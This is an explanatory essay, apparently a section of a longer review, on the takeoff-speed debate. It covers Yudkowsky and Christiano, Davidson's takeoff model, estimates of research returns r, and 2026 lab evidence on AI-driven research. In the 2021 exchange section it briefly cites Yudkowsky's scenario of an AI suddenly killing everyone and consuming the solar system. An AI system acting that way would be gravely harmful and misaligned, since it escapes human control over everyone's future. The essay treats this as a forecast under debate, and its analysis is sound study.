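dI/dt = O/R

Here I is a system's intelligence, and O is optimisation power, the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. This effort can come from the system's builders, the rest of the world and the system itself. R is recalcitrance, which is high when a lot of effort brings little improvement.

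If the system eventually supplies nearly all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, its growth depends on how recalcitrance changes. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear, and if it falls in inverse proportion, growth is hyperbolic. The formula covers the main cases in Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson but doesn't show which is correct. Recalcitrance is effort divided by the resulting rate of improvement, so the equation is close to a definition until someone measures how recalcitrance changes. Bostrom's arguments about how it might change at different stages were qualitative, and he thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

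### MIRI's turn to mathematics

On 13 April 2013, sixteen days before it released Yudkowsky's report, MIRI announced that it would concentrate on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its name for a stably self-improving AI with humane values. It classed the report as strategic research, which would get less than half of the budget. Yudkowsky had spent most of January to March on the report's topic, and Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on strategic work.

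MIRI explained that good strategic research was hard to buy, because few people had the necessary knowledge and most earlier analysis had never been written up clearly. Mathematicians could take up a precisely stated problem without sharing MIRI's assumptions about AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a MIRI speaker, apparently its director Luke Muehlhauser, gave two more reasons for doing technical work. He thought nobody else would start making progress on it, and he expected some strategic insights to come only from doing it.

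In MIRI's *2013 in review* (2014), Muehlhauser noted that Yudkowsky's report had enabled Grace's study but that MIRI still had to commission it. The report's web page had received about 3,500 unique views, compared with 15,500 for a post on when AI would arrive, though these figures leave out PDF downloads. He wrote that experienced professors were "not yet knocking down our door" for research topics, although many graduate students were asking. He also warned that, for one strategically important variable, it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to find evidence twice as likely under one answer as under the other.

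MIRI then went further in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), proposing to finish a few strategic projects and leave most such work to the Future of Humanity Institute and others. It still did some strategic work, and its *2014 review* (2015) counts 15 strategic analyses, 5 papers and 54 expert interviews for that year, alongside 14 technical papers and reports.

The programme received some attention, since Grace gathered data for it and Bostrom gave the problem a notation. Economists also worked on related questions. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed how automating research could, under some conditions, make output infinite in finite time. But neither the common table of positions nor the updated range of models that Yudkowsky proposed seems to have appeared in public by 2021, though members of the private list may have seen attempts. Models closer to what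 he wanted, such as Tom Davidson's, came later.

MIRI's stated reasons explain why it reassigned its own staff, but not why so few outsiders took up the research. The terms may have discouraged them, though this is an inference. An economist would have had to spend years on a subject with little academic standing, for a sponsor whose leading thinker already expected a particular answer.

### Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" and the 2021 exchange

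Paul Christiano had given Yudkowsky feedback on the report before its release. In February 2018, while working at OpenAI, he published the blog post *Takeoff speeds*. He wrote that he disagreed with many of the report's claims and assumptions but not with its central thesis or most of its arguments. He too thought an intelligence explosion very likely, but he expected weaker AI to transform the world first. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes Christiano as Hanson's successor in arguing for a gradual takeoff, reviving some of Hanson's arguments and adding new ones.

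Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent when he wrote, so even his slow takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards.

He argued mainly that people can usually build a worse version of a technology first, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. If a project could raise a given sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that merely transformed the world, and collected the profits in the meantime. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, which AI should be mediocre at before it is great at it. He conceded that nuclear weapons were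 a big exception to the historical pattern.

The best counterargument he knew was the leap from chimpanzees to humans. He thought the analogy to AI was weak because evolution had not selected chimpanzees for anything like scientific ability, whereas developers would optimise AI for usefulness from the start.

No full reply came for years. *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, a 2019 question on the forum LessWrong, said that 14 months had passed without a convincing rebuttal from an established researcher. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied there that the silence did not mean Yudkowsky and his colleagues agreed. He blamed "opportunity costs" and the number of separate pieces in their view. MIRI was still trying to keep its researchers' time for technical work.

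Yudkowsky went through the post passage by passage in a chat on 14 September 2021, then debated it with Christiano into the next day. MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November. Yudkowsky agreed that weaker precursors always exist but denied that they need have much effect. For example, Fermi's pile was almost critical an hour before it became critical. He said chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10 percent of the impact. He didn't accept that this comparison could be dismissed because evolution selected for other things. He argued that the change from chimpanzees to humans still showed that a small change in design can bring very general abilities.

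Yudkowsky was willing to argue the case on Christiano's test, provided that an AI consuming the solar system within days counted as a doubling of output. He expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, partly because regulation and slow adoption would keep earlier AI from affecting output much. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, for example, does little good when approval takes most of the time. Because regulation and slow adoption can limit AI's effect on output, the test is a poor measure of returns on cognitive reinvestment. If output leapt without a four-year doubling first, k might be very high, or regulators might have kept useful AI out of the economy.

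Yudkowsky also complained that the discussion was "shallow" compared with his 2013 report, which had used historical observations to argue for lower bounds on return curves. He wanted Christiano to explain human evolution with such curves and then rearrange them to describe engineers building AI. But neither Christiano's post nor Yudkowsky's commentary on it contains a formal return curve. The nearest thing is Yudkowsky's remark that a nuclear pile behaves very differently when its neutron multiplication factor, k, is 0.999 than when it is 1.001.

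That is true of where the process ends up, but its speed also depends on how long each round takes, as it did in Fermi's pile. When k is 1.001, a doubling takes about 693 rounds. If each round of AI self-improvement took a minute, a doubling would take less than twelve hours. If each round took a month, it would take almost 58 years. Neither man gave figures for how long the rounds would be or how quickly k would rise.

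Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for predictions to bet on instead. Christiano offered to bet on "literally anything at all", while Yudkowsky wanted him to write up his view of the next five years first. Eventually, Christiano gave an 8 percent probability that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one on how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but it is weak evidence about how much improvements in AI speed up AI research.

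## Growth models and measurements of research returns, 2021 to 2026

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy (a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving), produced most of the growth curves of the kind Yudkowsky had asked for. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether world output might grow by more than 30 percent a year at some point before 2100. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, but growth in world output has accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years. Growth theorists can explain the long acceleration with a loop in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that can do people's work could restore it, because firms can turn extra output into more AI.

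### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) deals with a shorter loop, in which AI does the research that improves AI. Davidson credits Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas and thanks Yudkowsky, among others, for feedback. In his summary post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he says Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast inspired the framework.

Davidson ranks every AI by its effective compute, the computation it would take to train that AI with the algorithms of 2020. A developer's effective compute is the product of the money it spends, the computation each dollar buys and the efficiency of its software. He describes takeoff by a distance and a speed, where the speed is how fast effective compute grows. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks than one that can do 20 percent of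 them, with tasks weighted by what people earned from them in 2020. In one of his worked examples, the distance is a factor of a million. If spending grows at a continuous rate of 30 percent a year, and computation per dollar and software efficiency at 40 percent each, effective compute grows at 110 percent and crossing that distance takes about 13 years.

Two kinds of feedback make the crossing faster. Impressive AI attracts investors, who pay for larger training runs. AI also automates part of the research on software and chips, so both improve faster, and the resulting AI can automate more of the research. Davidson illustrates the size of the second effect with a rough calculation. If 20,000 researchers double software efficiency every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He supposes that this figure will have risen a hundredfold, to 4 million, by the time AI can do all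 of the research. But the computers that trained such an AI could run perhaps 100 million copies of it on a tenth of their capacity, and he estimates that these copies would achieve the next doubling in about a month.

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the model on Astral Codex Ten in 2023. The model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty lesser ones, and Davidson ran it many times, drawing each parameter's value from a range. In the typical run, AI went from 20 to 100 percent of tasks in about three years, reaching 100 percent around 2043. Davidson expected AI far beyond human level 1 to 12 months after that. These forecasts date from January 2023, before the surge in AI investment that the model placed around 2034.

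The distance is one of the least certain inputs. Davidson thought it could be at most a factor of 10¹², because the largest training run then used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and his median guess for human-level AI was 10³⁶. Comparisons of brain size and ability, among animals and among people, pointed to a much smaller distance. He settled on a range from 10 to 10⁹, with the most weight near 10,000. In the model, Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is one of several low-end estimates of this one parameter.

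Davidson also expressed the old argument about bottlenecks as a number, ρ, which describes how far plentiful AI labour can make up for work that AI can't do. He used −0.5, based on similar cases in economics. With that value in the standard formula, output rises fourfold if unlimited AI labour covers half of the work and the other half stays as it was, and a hundredfold if AI covers 90 percent. The limit on output disappears as automation approaches 100 percent, so the result depends heavily on whether the last few tasks can be automated.

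Davidson separates the growth of AI's abilities from the growth of its effects, so his main measure avoids the weakness of Christiano's test, which relied on world output. But he assumes that ability rises smoothly with effective compute. MIRI's researchers expected that someone might find a different kind of AI that works much better than deep learning, which would make the distance on Davidson's scale irrelevant. Alexander observes that Davidson mostly assumes this won't happen.

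### The returns to software research

Much of the later debate is about a simpler case, the software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed and AI improves only through better algorithms. The central quantity is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once.

Let A be software efficiency and K the total research done so far, so that A = K^r. Once AI does all the research, suppose that the research done each year is proportional to A, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Then K grows at a rate proportional to K^r, and the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(1 − 1/r). When r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. When r is below 1, growth slows down. Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months:

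| r | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4 months | 75 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.8 | 57 months | 295 months |

At r = 1.2, the formula implies that infinitely many doublings would take 110 months in total, but real software would hit some limit first.

The threshold at r = 1 differs from Yudkowsky's threshold at k = 1, where k is the return per round of reinvestment. Growth is linear at k = 1, because each round adds as much as the last, but exponential at r = 1. At r = 0.8 the percentage growth rate falls, but efficiency still rises roughly as the fourth power of time, so each year adds more than the year before. Growth becomes linear only when r falls to 0.5. An r slightly below 1 therefore rules out a software intelligence explosion, but it produces nothing like Yudkowsky's fizzle, in which the total gain is finite.

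### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers need records of both inputs and outputs, which Katja Grace mostly lacked in 2013. When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho compared statistical methods for estimating r and applied them to several kinds of software. For the chess program Stockfish, they estimated r at about 0.8.

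Language models are harder to measure, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what goes into the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the available figures. Staff at the leading laboratories have grown two- or threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If research input as a whole triples each year, as they assume, the published estimates of software progress imply very different values of r:

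| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), small models | 1.5× | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, the largest models | 2.5× | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3× | 1.0 |
| All stages of training | 3.5× | 1.1 |
| All stages, a 2026 estimate | 10× | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the tripling of efficiency, which makes r equal to 1, the dividing line. The value of r also depends on which input is counted. With the same tripling, counting only researchers and assuming their number doubles each year gives an r of about 1.6, while counting only chips gives about 0.9.

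Forethought, a research organisation that Davidson had joined, published the most detailed forecasts based on r. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson argued that such an explosion was a serious possibility if AI took over all AI research. Davidson and Tom Houlden followed with *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), in which r ranged from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They gave about a 60 percent chance that the process would compress more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into less than a year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Three years of progress in under a year would be startling in practice, but it is far short of Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI passes quickly from rewriting its code to inventing molecular machinery.

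### Do the chips hold it back?

The main objection to these forecasts is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. By one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the other 90 percent went to experiments and other training. Past software progress came while the supply of chips was growing quickly, so measuring r over those years may attribute to researchers some progress that was partly due to hardware.

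Cost shares give an idea of how much this could matter because, if companies spend efficiently, an input's share of spending indicates how strongly research depends on it. Another estimate in the same review is that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Suppose that AI takes over that third, the chips for experiments stay fixed and r is 1. Doubling the AI workforce then raises research effort by only about 26 percent. For growth to accelerate, each doubling of software efficiency would have to make the AI workforce eight times as productive, rather than twice as productive as in the simple model.

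Davidson and others reply that an AI workforce would be smarter as well as larger, so it could choose better experiments and learn more from each. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments over time. Both replies are plausible, but there is little evidence to settle whether these effects amount to a factor of eight.

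Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure directly how well researchers can substitute for computing, using data from leading laboratories. When they treated all computing alike, researchers and computing were good substitutes. When they instead assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, the two were strong complements, so extra researchers would soon run short of chips. They could not tell from the data which assumption is right, and in the 2026 review, which they also worked on, they count the result as inconclusive.

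Research on the sources of past progress strengthens the objection. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The individual innovations they tested on small models, together with others from the literature, explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the transformer, whose advantage over the older design it replaced grows with model size. If progress works this way, some of the gains that seem to come from better software appear only when developers also buy more chips, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would not get them.

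### Conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration

The calculation with r assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also covers the present, when people do much of it. They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which is the same as r in the simple model;
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1 percent more capable;
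- the percentage by which capability rises when software becomes 1 percent more efficient.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even with no growth in staff or chips. They measure capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results into one score. On their figures, the product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. The loop therefore has about 60 percent of the strength required for this acceleration, though they think it is getting stronger.

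That conclusion depends on the first of the three quantities, the growth of software efficiency. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the loop is already strong enough. Underestimating the growth of research input could have the opposite effect. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research input may be growing much faster than threefold.

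Their condition could also hold for a while and then fail, an episode Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes of equal cost and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, overall efficiency only doubles. They also point out that AI might become very good at optimising algorithms, where it can check results easily, without improving much at the work that drives the wider economy.

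The wider economy can also create a feedback loop, however. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which higher output can fund more research and advances in one field can help others. In the simulation, complete automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other fields lead to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough. The objection about experiments is much weaker here because the stock of chips can grow, but the need for factories slows the process.

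*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Mikhail Burtsev, 2026) defines the closest measure to Yudkowsky's k, a reproduction number that compares how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. As in Fermi's pile, the speed of growth also depends on how long each cycle takes. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, an extra gain needs at least 23 months to double, however many researchers and chips a laboratory adds. With a one-month cycle, it needs about four months.

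Burtsev also considers several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose there are two, and each has a reproduction number of 0.7 by itself but gains another 0.4 from the other's advances. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Yudkowsky tended to hold both that returns are high enough for an explosion and that they are high enough within a single project for a local one, but the first claim could be true without the second.

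### How much of the programme this completes

Yudkowsky proposed, as a first step, turning each speaker's position into growth curves. Davidson did this thoroughly for one position, the gradual but fast takeoff that Christiano and others at Open Philanthropy expected. Nobody seems to have done the same for Yudkowsky's own position. His argument from hominid evolution still has no curve that a modeller could check against the fossil record.

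The programme's second step was a common model in which a reader could reconstruct every position. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* partly does this, by letting anyone run Davidson's model on a website with their own parameters. Alexander tried it and found that most changes moved the dates without removing the explosion. He could remove it by making researchers very bad at working in parallel or by making the bottlenecks extreme. The site can therefore represent scepticism about returns, but not the expectation of a sudden new kind of AI, because no setting produces one.

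The third step was to start from a wide range of models and update them on history. Davidson and his colleagues average over many parameter values, but they choose the ranges by judgement. The estimates of r use historical data, though they inform only one parameter in one family of curves. The economist Benjamin Jones has proposed a related programme of measurement. His *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models the "marginal returns to intelligence" in different fields of research and suggests linking them to AI benchmarks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the dynamics of self-improvement poorly understood and asks for "recursive improvement scaling laws" that would predict the whole curve from its first few points, which is close to what Yudkowsky wanted in 2013.

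The newer work doesn't always trace its origins to Yudkowsky's report. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists Yudkowsky and Bostrom as early theorists and credits Davidson and his co-authors with the concrete mathematical models. Cunningham and colleagues say Yudkowsky popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", but trace the economics to Aghion, Jones and Jones in 2017 and to Davidson in 2023.

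### Evidence from the laboratories

By 2026 AI was doing enough research for people to look for the feedback loop directly. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported that its own staff were roughly four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues find the sizes of these effects hard to interpret because they come from people's own impressions, but consider the upward trend clear.

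Another figure in their review comes from Favaro and Clark (2026), who reported that each engineer was merging roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But a laboratory can write far more code without making discoveries any faster. Laboratories also publish almost nothing about how much they spend running AI for research, which outsiders would need to know to estimate the strength of the loop.

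Even if AI had doubled the speed of progress, that would not show that r is above 1. Suppose AI tools double every researcher's output once and then stop improving, while staff and chips keep growing as before. Progress at first runs twice as fast, but the easier discoveries run out sooner and the pace drifts back to what it was. If r is 1 and software efficiency normally triples each year, the laboratory ends up about seven and a half months ahead of where it would have been. Burtsev also makes the converse point that a self-sustaining loop may at first grow too slowly for anyone to notice. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator would have to know whether, over several generations of models, each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset the work getting harder.

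Tests of how well AI does research by itself give mixed results. Drawing on the technical documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, Cunningham and colleagues report that the models generally do better on optimisation problems than people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. Si and colleagues (2025) found that AI's ideas for AI research earn high ratings compared with people's, while Trehan and Chopra (2026) found weaknesses in AI's research taste and in how it carries out the work.

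Benchmark questions also differ from the problems that come up in training a real language model, so good scores may overstate how much AI can do in a laboratory. The remaining weaknesses matter because the forecasts based on r apply only once AI can do all of the research.
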